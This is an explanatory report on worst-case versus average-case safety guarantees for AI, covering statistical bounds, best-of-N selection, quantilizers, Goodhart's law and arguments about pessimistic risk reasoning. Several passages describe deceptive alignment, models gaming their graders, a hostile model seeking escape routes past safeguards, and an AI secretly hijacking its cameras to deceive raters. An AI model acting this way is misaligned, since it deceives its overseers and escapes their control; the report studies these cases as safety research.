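# Worst-case and average-case standards for AI alignment guarantees

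## What a safety guarantee for an AI system consists of

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. There are two natural standards for deciding whether a system is aligned. An average-case standard judges a system by its expected performance over a stated distribution of inputs. A worst-case standard requires that a system not fail in a stated way on any input in a stated set. A system can perform very well on average and still fail the worst-case standard. Researchers have argued for years over how much that matters and whether anyone could ever show that a system meets the worst-case standard.

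This report treats an AI system as a function that takes a situation and returns an action. For a chess program, the situation is a position and the action is a move. Language models also fit this pattern, but their answers involve chance. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a probability distribution over the next token. The software draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different answers, so we can ask how likely a harmful answer is even for a single prompt.

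Developers produce such a function by training a neural network, whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable weights. They run the network on examples, score the results and change the weights to improve the average score. If all examples count equally, a mistake on one in a million moves that average by about a millionth, so training does correspondingly little to correct it.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, examines the gap between good average behavior and rare disasters in its research note *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Its running example is a powerful AI engineering assistant, *M*, that takes a user's project description, *x*, and proposes an action, *M*(*x*). The proposals are generally good, but the assistant should never propose something that causes harm on a huge scale, such as building a doomsday device.

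### The four parts

A guarantee about the assistant must specify which proposals count as failures, which project descriptions it covers, how strong the claim is, and what evidence supports it.

The failure predicate *F*(*x*, *a*) is a rule that returns 1 if action *a* in situation *x* counts as the failure in question, and 0 if it does not. The Alignment Research Center assumes a "catastrophe detector" that serves as this rule for the assistant, but admits that nobody yet knows how to build a good one. Nazeri and colleagues need a predicate they can run today, so they allow a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The guarantee covers only what the predicate detects, so a proof based on a list of banned words covers only the use of those words.

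*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) explains that a guarantee about harm also needs a world model, meaning a mathematical description of what the system's outputs lead to. A predicate over inputs and outputs can catch forbidden text, but it doesn't cover the text's effects in the world. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the world model would have to be very detailed, since whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it.

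The situations covered by a guarantee can range from a single prompt to every input the system can accept. If the claim involves averages or probabilities, whoever makes it must also specify how often each situation occurs, which turns the set into a distribution. The deployment distribution, the mix of inputs and situations a system meets in real use, is the one that ultimately matters. Developers have no samples from it before release, so they test on a different distribution and hope it is close.

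Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in training or testing and those the system later encounters. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. One might conclude that the car fails less than once in a million miles, but only in similar driving conditions. If human drivers get used to autonomous cars and drive more aggressively around them, the figure may no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers of powerful AI to assume that shift will occur, because such systems will create unprecedented situations.

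Deceptive alignment is a harder case, in which a model with other aims behaves well in training so that it can act on those aims later. Honest and deceptive models would both be likely to do well on tests, so good results do little to tell them apart.

The strength of a safety claim depends on whether it holds on average, with high probability or always, and each of these has its own formula below. Stronger claims need stronger evidence. The easiest evidence to gather comes from ordinary testing on sampled inputs. Adversarial training goes further, because developers search for inputs on which the model fails and train it on them. Developers can also study the network's internal workings or try to prove mathematically that it has certain properties. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety case" for a structured argument, based on such evidence, that a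 system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Tests on samples can support a claim about averages or probabilities, provided that the samples resemble deployment. A claim about every member of a set too large to check takes a proof or something close to one, because testers can miss a failure however many tests they run. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, and that users got around its safeguards within a day.

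### Three standards for one assistant

Suppose that the engineering assistant proposes a disastrous action on one in a million of the project descriptions that users send. Let *D* be the distribution of those descriptions, and let *U*(*x*, *a*) be a score from 0 to 1 for how good action *a* is in situation *x*. The average-case standard sets a pass mark *u* for the expected score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,U(x, M(x))\,] \ge u$$

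By this standard the assistant looks excellent. If it earns full marks on everything else, its average is 0.999999, and a test on 10,000 sampled descriptions has only about a 1 percent chance of including even one of the bad ones. Scores could also go below zero, and deducting a billion points for a disaster would lower the true average to about −999. But testers can deduct those points only if they come across a disaster, and they probably won't in 10,000 samples.

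A high-probability guarantee drops the score and bounds the chance of failure directly:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,F(x, M(x)) = 1\,] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{with confidence } 1 - \delta$$

*ε* is the highest failure rate that the guarantee tolerates. *δ* is the highest probability that the testing procedure yields a false bound through bad luck. At 99 percent confidence, *δ* is 0.01, so this happens at most one time in a hundred. With the same behavior, the assistant meets a threshold of one in 100,000 and misses a threshold of one in ten million, so whether it passes depends on the *ε* that somebody chose.

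Showing that it meets the threshold is a separate job. Nazeri and colleagues apply a standard statistical tool, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to language models. After *n* independent tests without a failure, it puts the failure rate at no more than

$$1 - (\delta/2)^{1/n}$$

which at 99 percent confidence is roughly 5.3 divided by *n*. A developer who wants to claim a rate below one in 100,000 therefore needs about 530,000 clean tests. A million clean tests bring the bound down only to about five in a million, so the inference about the self-driving car is a little generous even on unchanged roads.

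The worst-case standard has no probabilities in it:

$$\text{for all } x \in S: \quad F(x, M(x)) = 0$$

Here *S* is the stated set of situations. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, likewise frames alignment verification as checking that a condition holds for every input in a chosen domain. The assistant fails if *S* contains even one description that leads to disaster, however rarely anyone would send it. The standard therefore becomes more demanding as *S* grows. The assistant may well pass if *S* contains only designs for footbridges, but it fails if *S* contains every text the assistant can accept.

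Language models sample their answers, so the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt is rarely exactly zero, as Nazeri and colleagues note. If the formula were read strictly, almost any language model would fail it. A workable version has to require that the chance stay below some tiny number for every prompt in *S*, which combines the worst case over prompts with a probability over answers.

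The worst-case standard also ignores usefulness. An assistant that returned a blank page for every project would pass, though its average score would be close to zero. People who ask for worst-case guarantees nearly always want good average performance as well. The Alignment Research Center makes this explicit by assuming that a useful assistant exists that never sets off the detector.

### Where the dispute came from

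The argument took its present form in 2017 and 2018. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared AI alignment to computer security. An input of one kilobyte can take about 10<sup>2400</sup> values. If 10<sup>100</sup> of those make a program misbehave, random inputs will not hit one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program may find one. Early in 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an average-case guarantee on the training distribution is not enough, because a powerful system that fails rarely, or only in new circumstances, can still do irreversible damage quickly. He thought worst-case guarantees were achievable for a narrow class of failures, those in which the system applies its intelligence to doing the harmful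 thing. But he also considered the difficulty of achieving them one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built by ordinary machine learning might prove impossible. The usual reply is that no neural network meets a worst-case standard. This is too strong if taken literally, since existing tools can verify small networks over bounded ranges of input, as Agarwal points out, but it is much harder to dispute for large general-purpose models. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, reported that all machine learning systems of the day were open to adversarial attack, including programs that play games at a superhuman level. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini told alignment researchers that over nine thousand papers in ten years had brought very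 limited progress on protecting image classifiers.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, gives a current statement of the strict position. On this view, the mission of alignment research is to ensure that catastrophic failures never occur, and a success rate of 99.9 percent is little reassurance because the other 0.1 percent may include the failure that matters. But Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system. Navaie also declines to name a target failure rate, and asks for evidence in proportion to how severe and irreversible a failure would be.

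Other researchers hold that the worst-case demand cannot be met, at least for language models. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model's internal states toward a region that looks safe, disclaims any worst-case guarantee because safety data are finite, the number of possible outputs is vast, and an internal state that looks safe can still lead to unsafe text. Agarwal argues more generally that no verifier can be reliable, cover every input and run in a practical amount of time all at once, though any two of these are possible together.

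Much current work falls between these camps. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research toward both systems that are certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept either a proof or a sound bound. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, took a different intermediate position in a 2019 discussion of the essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. He agreed that AI systems need very low failure rates, but thought developers should avoid building a powerful adversary so that safeguards never have to withstand one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe another approach, defense in depth, as increasingly common in AI safety. Its supporters accept that no single technique guarantees safety and combine several protections, so that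 some can fail while the others still work. This works only to the extent that the protections do not all fail in the same situations.

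## How optimization makes rare failures likely

A failure rate measured on random samples predicts how often a system will fail only if the system also acts on random samples. Many AI systems instead search through options for one that scores well, which is a form of optimization. A chess program compares a great many moves and plays the one with the best evaluation. A language model can write hundreds of answers to one question, and a second program then returns the answer with the highest score. This kind of search can turn an outcome that is very rare among the options into the usual result.

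### The best of many draws

In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this with random numbers. Suppose we draw one number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It exceeds 4 with a probability *p* of about 0.003 percent, or one in 32,000. Now suppose we draw *N* numbers and keep the largest. The chance that every one of them stays below 4 is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the largest exceeds 4 with probability

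$$1-(1-p)^N$$

This probability is about 27 percent for *N* = 10,000. For *N* = 1,000,000, the chance of falling short is about 2 in 100 trillion. Only the rule for choosing among the draws has changed.

The same formula applies to the engineering assistant from the previous section. If one in a million of the proposals it might write for a project is disastrous, software that collects a million of them will have at least one disastrous proposal about 63 percent of the time. Whether the software picks a disastrous proposal depends on the scores. If disastrous proposals outscore everything else, it picks one whenever one is present. If the scores are unrelated to disaster, it picks a disastrous proposal one time in a million, the same as if it had taken a single proposal at random. If disastrous proposals score badly, a longer search makes picking one even less likely. Garrabrant's example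 belongs to the first case, because the search is for large numbers and the rare event is a large number.

Garrabrant's other example shows how a small error in the goal can decide the result. An optimizer draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and chooses the one furthest from 0.499. The top of the range is slightly further away than the bottom, but only numbers above 0.998 are further away than 0 is. With ten draws, there is about a 2 percent chance of getting such a number, and otherwise the chosen number is equally likely to be above or below 0.499. With a million draws, such a number is practically certain to appear, so the chosen number will almost certainly be near 1. If the goal is to be furthest from 0.501 instead, it will almost certainly be near 0.

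| Number of draws | Winner is in the upper half (target 0.499) | Winner is in the upper half (target 0.501) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

A tester who tried both targets with ten draws would see hardly any difference between them. The example relies on a near tie between two very different options, and many real choices have no such tie.

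### What selection costs a guarantee

Jessica Taylor, also at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, which limits how hard a system optimizes. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. According to MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution. For the top 1 percent, the limit is 100 times.

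The proof, which appears in Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), is short. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up what remains, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was:

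$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

If *c*(*a*) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, we can multiply both sides by *c*(*a*) and add up over all actions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

Counting each failure as 1 and everything else as 0 turns this into a bound on failure rates. When the assistant picks from the top fraction *q* of its proposals, a base failure rate of *ε* becomes at most *ε*/*q*. If one in a million proposals is disastrous, picking from the top 1 percent raises the rate to one in 10,000 at worst. Picking from the top millionth gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing. The worst case occurs when every disastrous proposal lies in the top fraction, so tightening the bound requires knowing something about where the failures rank.

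A similar rule holds for choosing the best of *N* samples, with *N* in place of 1/*q*. An action can be chosen only if it is among the samples, so selection raises its probability by a factor of at most *N*. Suppose a developer will return the best of 256 answers and wants a failure rate below one in 10,000. If the developer tests only single random answers, it must show a failure rate below about one in 2.6 million, which takes about 256 times as many tests without a failure as showing a rate below one in 10,000. Testing the whole procedure, including selection, would take only the smaller number of tests, but each test would require 256 answers, so the developer has to generate about as many answers either way.

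Quantilizers have not become a standard safety measure. The bound depends on the base distribution's expected harm, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks how anyone would estimate that harm or decide how much risk to accept. MIRI also reported that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. For example, if the system picks from the top tenth at every step of a ten-step plan, the probability of a particular plan can rise by a factor of ten billion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects the method because it restricts the system's planning everywhere to prevent trouble in a few places.

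Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games with deliberately flawed scores and found mixed results. One score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and the agent that maximized it leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than the maximizers in all three games, but the hopping game was the only one where a quantilizer clearly did better than an agent that simply imitated the human players.

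### When the score and the goal come apart

The bound gives the most harm that selection could do. The actual harm depends on whether failures score well. This connects to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose that a score is the sum of an option's true value and an error. A search for high scores then favors options with large positive errors as well as options with high true value.

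How much of an extreme score comes from true value and how much from error depends on the tails of their distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. If true value and error follow independent bell curves of equal width centered on zero, an option that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5, which is half its score but still well above average. Very large values are much less rare in a heavy-tailed distribution. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value still follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an option that scores 100 almost certainly has a huge error and an ordinary true value.

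Two papers analyze Goodhart's law mathematically. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which optimizing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the measure's error is independent of true value and light-tailed, selecting for ever higher scores can raise true value without limit. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, expected true value falls back to its level before selection. The paper calls this catastrophic, although the outcome is only as bad as not optimizing.

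Kwa and colleagues also studied a common safeguard for language models trained against a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a human judge. The safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the change over everything the model does, so a large change in the probability of a rare action can add very little to it. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a KL divergence of only about 0.08, less than the 0.19 that comes from choosing the better of two random answers. This change makes the action 10,000 times as likely, whereas a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could make it at most 100 times as likely. The Alignment Forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* places both limits in a single family of distance measures, with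 the quantilizer at the strict end. Because the KL penalty for making rare actions much more likely is so small, a model facing a heavy-tailed reward can reach any average reward at almost no penalty by producing extreme scores very rarely.

In the same paper, two open reward models gave scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which is fairly reassuring because it suggests that their errors are light-tailed too. But the favorable theorem also assumes that error and true value are independent, and Kwa and colleagues thought that real reward models probably violate this. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goal and error both followed bell curves and the goal varied more than the error, the goal still rose with the measure. In a heavy-tailed example where large errors tended to accompany low true value, optimization drove the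 goal to its minimum, and did so faster when the tail was lighter. So the shape of the tail isn't enough to predict the effect of optimization without knowing something about how errors relate to the goal.

Work from 2026 compares the scores of good and bad answers directly. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, considered problems with answers that are either right or wrong. The best of *N* is right only if the top-scoring right answer beats the top-scoring wrong one. As *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) recalls, the largest of *N* draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above the mean. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more spread, the wrong ones therefore catch up at roughly

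$$N^{*}=e^{d^2/(2s^2)}$$

Here *d* is the gap between the mean scores of right and wrong answers, and *s* is the gap between their standard deviations. If *d* is 1, *N*\* is about 260 when *s* is 0.3 and about 270,000 when *s* is 0.2. A developer who tests with ten samples per question could see accuracy improve without knowing which of these cases applies.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, and this combination eventually makes more sampling harmful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns, in which true quality rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking how score rank relates to true quality in a sample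 of answers, and using the result to decide when to limit sampling.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyzes a system that generates several answers, removes those that a safety filter rejects and returns the remaining answer with the highest score. If one in 10,000 generated answers is harmful but passes the filter, and the reward model ranks such answers first, generating about 46,000 answers makes a harmful result 99 percent likely. This can happen even when the filter and the reward model both have tiny average errors. In a simulation, harmful answers that passed the filter made up 1 percent of all generated answers. They scored lower on average than the safe ones, but their scores varied five times as much. When at least one answer passed the filter, the system returned a harmful answer about 2 percent of the time if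 it had generated one answer and 99.96 percent of the time if it had generated 8,192.

Real language models showed a much smaller effect. Wachi and colleagues used a small open model to generate 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from collections of adversarial requests. With one candidate per prompt, a separate classifier labeled 9.1 percent of the answers that passed the filter as harmful. Selecting from 256 candidates raised that share to 13.4 percent with one reward model but lowered it to 6.8 percent with another, using the same answers and filter. Selection can therefore make a system safer, although the second result doesn't guarantee this for searches of more than 256 answers.

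### How a system's own errors lead it astray

A system can also end up in situations it wasn't tested on without searching for anything. Suppose a car learns to steer by copying a careful driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so almost all of the training examples come from there. After one small mistake, the car is near the edge, where it has seen few examples and is more likely to make another mistake.

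Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a bound on this effect in 2010, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, built on it. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action with probability *ε* in the situations that the expert encounters, and each step of a task costs between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the learner's total cost *J*(*π*) can exceed the expert's cost *J*(*π*\*) by as much as the square of the task's length times the error rate:

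$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives a bound on the number of steps an imitation learner loses in a task of *T* steps. If the learner errs with probability *ε* at each step in the expert's situations, it makes its first mistake at step *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*t*−1</sup>. If it never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, *T* − *t* + 1 in total. Summing these losses, weighted by their probabilities, gives at most *T*²*ε*. For a task of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the expected loss is about 48 steps, compared with 0.1 for a learner that recovers at once from every mistake. The learner that never recovers thus fails on 0.01 percent of steps in the expert's situations and nearly 5 percent in its own.

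The bound describes a worst case, and some methods avoid it. Ross and colleagues let the learner act, asked the expert what to do in the situations it reached, and also trained it on those answers. The extra cost then grows only in proportion to the length of the task, if the expert could recover from a wrong action at limited cost. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain copying can also achieve linear growth with a different training objective, the logarithmic loss. This result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner can represent the expert's behavior, and that the learner uses the same rules at every step. When the expert's choices are partly random, quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable.

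Language models read their own earlier output, so their mistakes become part of the input. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total of numbers that they looked up in a list. In the main test, the models had to answer without working through the problem first. Most were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then varied the number of errors in the record of earlier turns, and the models did worse on later turns when the record contained more errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not.

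That remedy may not extend to harder work. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the input reduced performance by 10 to 20 percent. Feedback about the errors did not remove the effect, and further training and cleaning up the input removed only part of it. Tests of isolated steps would miss this kind of failure, but testers can at least measure it by running tasks at full length, so that the system reaches the situations its own mistakes produce.

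### How much average-case evidence is still worth

Average-case success still means something under optimization. If one option in a billion is disastrous, the highest-scoring of 10,000 random options is disastrous at most once in 100,000 searches. The rate is that high only if the score favors disasters, and the second reward model in the filter study favored safe answers. A reader of Garrabrant's argument similarly objected that optimization brings out strange cases only if they are the best solutions or something can exploit them.

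Average-case evidence loses its value when the search is strong enough. A plan of 100 steps with ten options at each step is one of 10<sup>100</sup> possible plans. A planner that could find the highest-scoring one might choose a plan that random sampling would almost certainly never produce, and no practical number of random tests would provide useful evidence about it. The value of average-case evidence for advanced AI systems therefore depends largely on whether they will search in this way.

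Alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the need for a flawless grader comes from a particular AI design, and that a different design would not need one. In the design Turner criticized, one part of an AI proposes plans, another part grades them, and the first part's only goal is to get high grades. This gives the system an incentive to look for plans that fool the grader, and Turner doubted that anyone could build a flawless grader.

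Turner compared two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. As he gets smarter, he notices flaws in her judgment and eventually looks for ways to get top marks without working. The other child wants to work hard and behave well. He may sometimes misjudge a plan, but he has no reason to look for one that would fool his mother. Turner accepted that anyone who compares options will sometimes choose one because they overrated it, but such errors are usually small when the options are few and ordinary.

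This is a good objection to treating unlimited search against a fixed score as the model for all intelligent behavior. It doesn't help with systems that already search this way, such as those that use a reward model to choose the best of *N* answers. Turner also set aside training. Developers still use imperfect scores to decide how to change a network's weights, so flaws in the scores can influence the goals the network learns. Someone would have to produce the second child and then check whether the attempt had worked. Even then, outsiders could look for inputs that make the system fail, as they have done with game-playing programs.

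Garrabrant called certainty that an AI system will be safe an impossibly high standard. He asked instead for a deep formal understanding of how such systems work, comparable to what engineers have for steam engines and rockets. His argument applies even without an adversary, because any search can magnify a small probability or a small error in the goal. The argument does not settle whether people should make pessimistic assumptions about AI risk in general, or how rare failures add up when many copies of a system act independently. It does give developers a reason to find out why a system's failures are rare, since nobody could have predicted from the 9.1 percent failure rate alone that one reward model would raise it and the other would lower it.

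## Worst-case behavior of a system versus worst-case assumptions about risk

The worst-case standard requires a system to behave well on every input. "Worst-case thinking" can also mean assuming the worst when estimating the risk of a disaster or choosing what to work on. Neither implies the other. An engineer can require a dam to withstand a once-in-a-thousand-years flood without expecting one this year, and someone who thinks an AI disaster is likely can still consider it a waste of effort to demand good behavior on every input.

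In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), the computer security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the habit of imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He objected that this considers only half of a decision's costs and benefits and can support either side of any argument. For example, a nuclear plant might melt down, but without the plant society might run short of power and collapse. Schneier is also the person named in Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) when a character wants someone who can vouch for a project leader's security skills. His objection is compatible with designing systems for the worst case, just as a locksmith can design for the most skilled burglar in town without believing that every house will be burgled.

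### Reasons to assume the worst

In 2021, the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris listed several reasons why people in AI safety assume that things will go as badly as they can. He thought people often confused these reasons, and that each called for a different reply to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

One reason is that something may be looking for the flaw. Shlegeris expects that if ten smart people check the plans of an AI that wants to do harm, the AI will come up with a harmful plan that all ten miss. Such a plan may well be unusual, but that doesn't make the AI unlikely to choose it, because the AI is selecting for plans that are harmful and hard to spot, as with the best-of-*N* searches described earlier. An objector would have to show that nothing is selecting for harm, or that harmful plans do not exist or are too hard to find. One commenter added that the search need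 not be hostile, since people who use ordinary software just to get their work done still run into cases that the programmers never considered.

Things can also go badly without an opponent if most of the possible results are bad. Evan Hubinger and coauthors, for example, argued that more paths through training lead to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment. Someone making this kind of argument should reject the objection that the bad result is far-fetched, because they think it is the typical one. The two sides should then discuss how common bad results are.

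Cryptographers, by contrast, assume the worst so that their methods will also work in milder cases. They invented ways to communicate privately by supposing that an eavesdropper reads every message. Few believed this about ordinary messages, but a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one. Some alignment researchers likewise assume that nobody will be able to read a network's internal workings, because they want a method that does not depend on it. They can agree that this assumption is surprisingly pessimistic and still work on the problem, as long as nobody has shown that the assumption makes it impossible. But another commenter, who had written a doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, expected most of them to make the problem impossible and had more hope for assumptions based on experiments with current models.

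Pessimistic scenarios can also be the ones where work does the most good. Suppose the chance of success, *p*, follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises with the amount of progress *x* that researchers make. A little more progress then raises the chance at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dx}=p(1-p)$$

When work improves the log-odds of success by a small fixed amount, the gain in probability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of success. This product is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 percent, so the same work raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50 percent as at either extreme. Yudkowsky describes a project with odds of a million to one against it, where good advice that made the odds five times better would still leave them at 200,000 to one against. The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15 percent chance of success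 to about 47 percent.

Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely can agree that a worse-than-expected scenario is improbable and still have reason to work on it, because that is where effort makes a difference. For someone who thinks disaster is more likely than not, the same argument favors working on scenarios that are better than expected. A commenter pointed out that the choice also depends on what other people are doing, since the most promising scenarios may already have plenty of people working on them.

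Many small risks can add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join an AI's data labelers and poison its training data, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of at least one happening would be almost 10 percent. A commenter who had worked at a mortgage company recalled software that relied on a dozen outside services, each of which worked at least 95 percent of the time. If each worked exactly 95 percent of the time and failed independently, all twelve would work at once only 54 percent of the time. So it makes sense to spend some effort preventing a particular scenario even if it probably won't happen.

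Shlegeris also mentions the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their plans. A later reviewer complained that additions like this made the essay a list without a unifying idea, and that it gave replies without explaining the deeper differences between the arguments.

Mary Phuong, another researcher, had suggested reducing the list to two questions: when should people expect things to go badly, and when should they concentrate on the cases where things do? A hostile search and a mostly bad set of results belong under the first question. The cryptographer's method and the search for the most useful work belong under the second. This is an improvement because it separates predictions from choices about what to study. However, the hundred small risks fit under both questions, since each is unlikely but together they may not be. The first question also covers both a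 hostile model and an unlucky training run, which call for different calculations.

### A training run and a hostile model

Suppose a developer is about to train a powerful model, and 5 percent of the models that training might produce, counting each in proportion to its likelihood, would try to take control from people. The risk of getting a dangerous model is then 5 percent. Training adjusts weights to improve a score and doesn't search for dangerous models, and a dangerous model that is never trained can't influence the process. A method that makes dangerous models half as common therefore halves the risk.

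The calculation changes once a dangerous model is running. Say its safeguards have *k* openings that would let it escape control. A system that acted at random might never hit one, but a hostile model will look for them. If it has an even chance of finding each opening, independently of the others, the overall risk before training starts is

$$0.05\times\left(1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k\right)$$

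With ten openings, the risk is almost exactly 5 percent. Closing five of them lowers it only to 4.8 percent, and closing nine lowers it to 2.5 percent. The developer could get the same reduction as closing nine by making dangerous models half as common and leaving all ten openings alone. If a more capable model found each opening 99 percent of the time, partial repairs would barely help, since closing nine of the ten would still leave the risk at 4.95 percent.

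One mistake is to treat training as an opponent and reject a method because it could conceivably produce a dangerous model, however rarely. Another is to treat a hostile model's behavior as random and accept safeguards that block 99 percent of its escape routes because they seem to leave only a 1 percent risk. Shlegeris admitted that he had confused the two kinds of argument until the day before he wrote about them.

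The 5 percent is hard to estimate, though, and picking possible models at random would be a poor way to do it. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a lecture in which Paul Christiano warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If models that game the grading are also more likely to be dangerous, training will favor dangerous models without anyone looking for them. Repeated training runs also raise the risk. If each run has an independent 5 percent chance of producing a dangerous model, 14 runs are slightly more likely than not to produce at least one. One of Shlegeris's readers described a world in which developers keep training new models until one is able to take over. In that world, even a tiny chance per run would eventually produce such a model.

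### Rejecting a proposal because of one failure story

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes a research approach that can easily look like a prediction of doom. Christiano thinks of a method for training AI, then looks for a plausible story in which it produces a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects the method. He also rejects any method that would leave its users unable to compete with people who use less careful ones.

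Christiano begins with an AI that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos they would rate highly. In his failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows people a pleasant fiction. Developers might respond by training AI assistants to point out what the raters missed. But the assistants may not be able to tell what is happening outside the cameras' view if the AI learned its picture of the world through a search too large to divide into pieces they can check.

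Christiano's next proposal was to search only for models of the world that people can understand. As a story of how this could fail, he imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. The story was inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He then found a less extreme version that posed the same difficulty, and went back to improving the proposal. A story can therefore be ruled out if it contradicts something people know about the world, but not just because it is odd or unlikely.

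His reasons for such a strict rule were practical. Thinking of one failure is often easier than working out how a method will usually behave, and researchers can study simple, extreme cases without waiting to see what future AI looks like. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent, and named feasibility as one of his biggest worries about the approach.

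Holding a method to a worst-case standard does not require believing that an AI catastrophe is likely. Christiano thought the camera story was fairly likely to happen eventually but "far from certain", and he rejected the method anyway. In the discussion that followed, he told Yudkowsky that much of their disagreement about the odds came from his being more confident in "winging it", at least until early AI systems changed the situation. In 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent.

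Christiano's more recent estimates are much more alarming. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, citing how soon AI might surpass people at almost everything and weak security and risk management at the leading companies. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that developments over the previous three to six months had also alarmed him. These arguments are about how AI development is going, and people can accept or reject them whatever they think of his research method.

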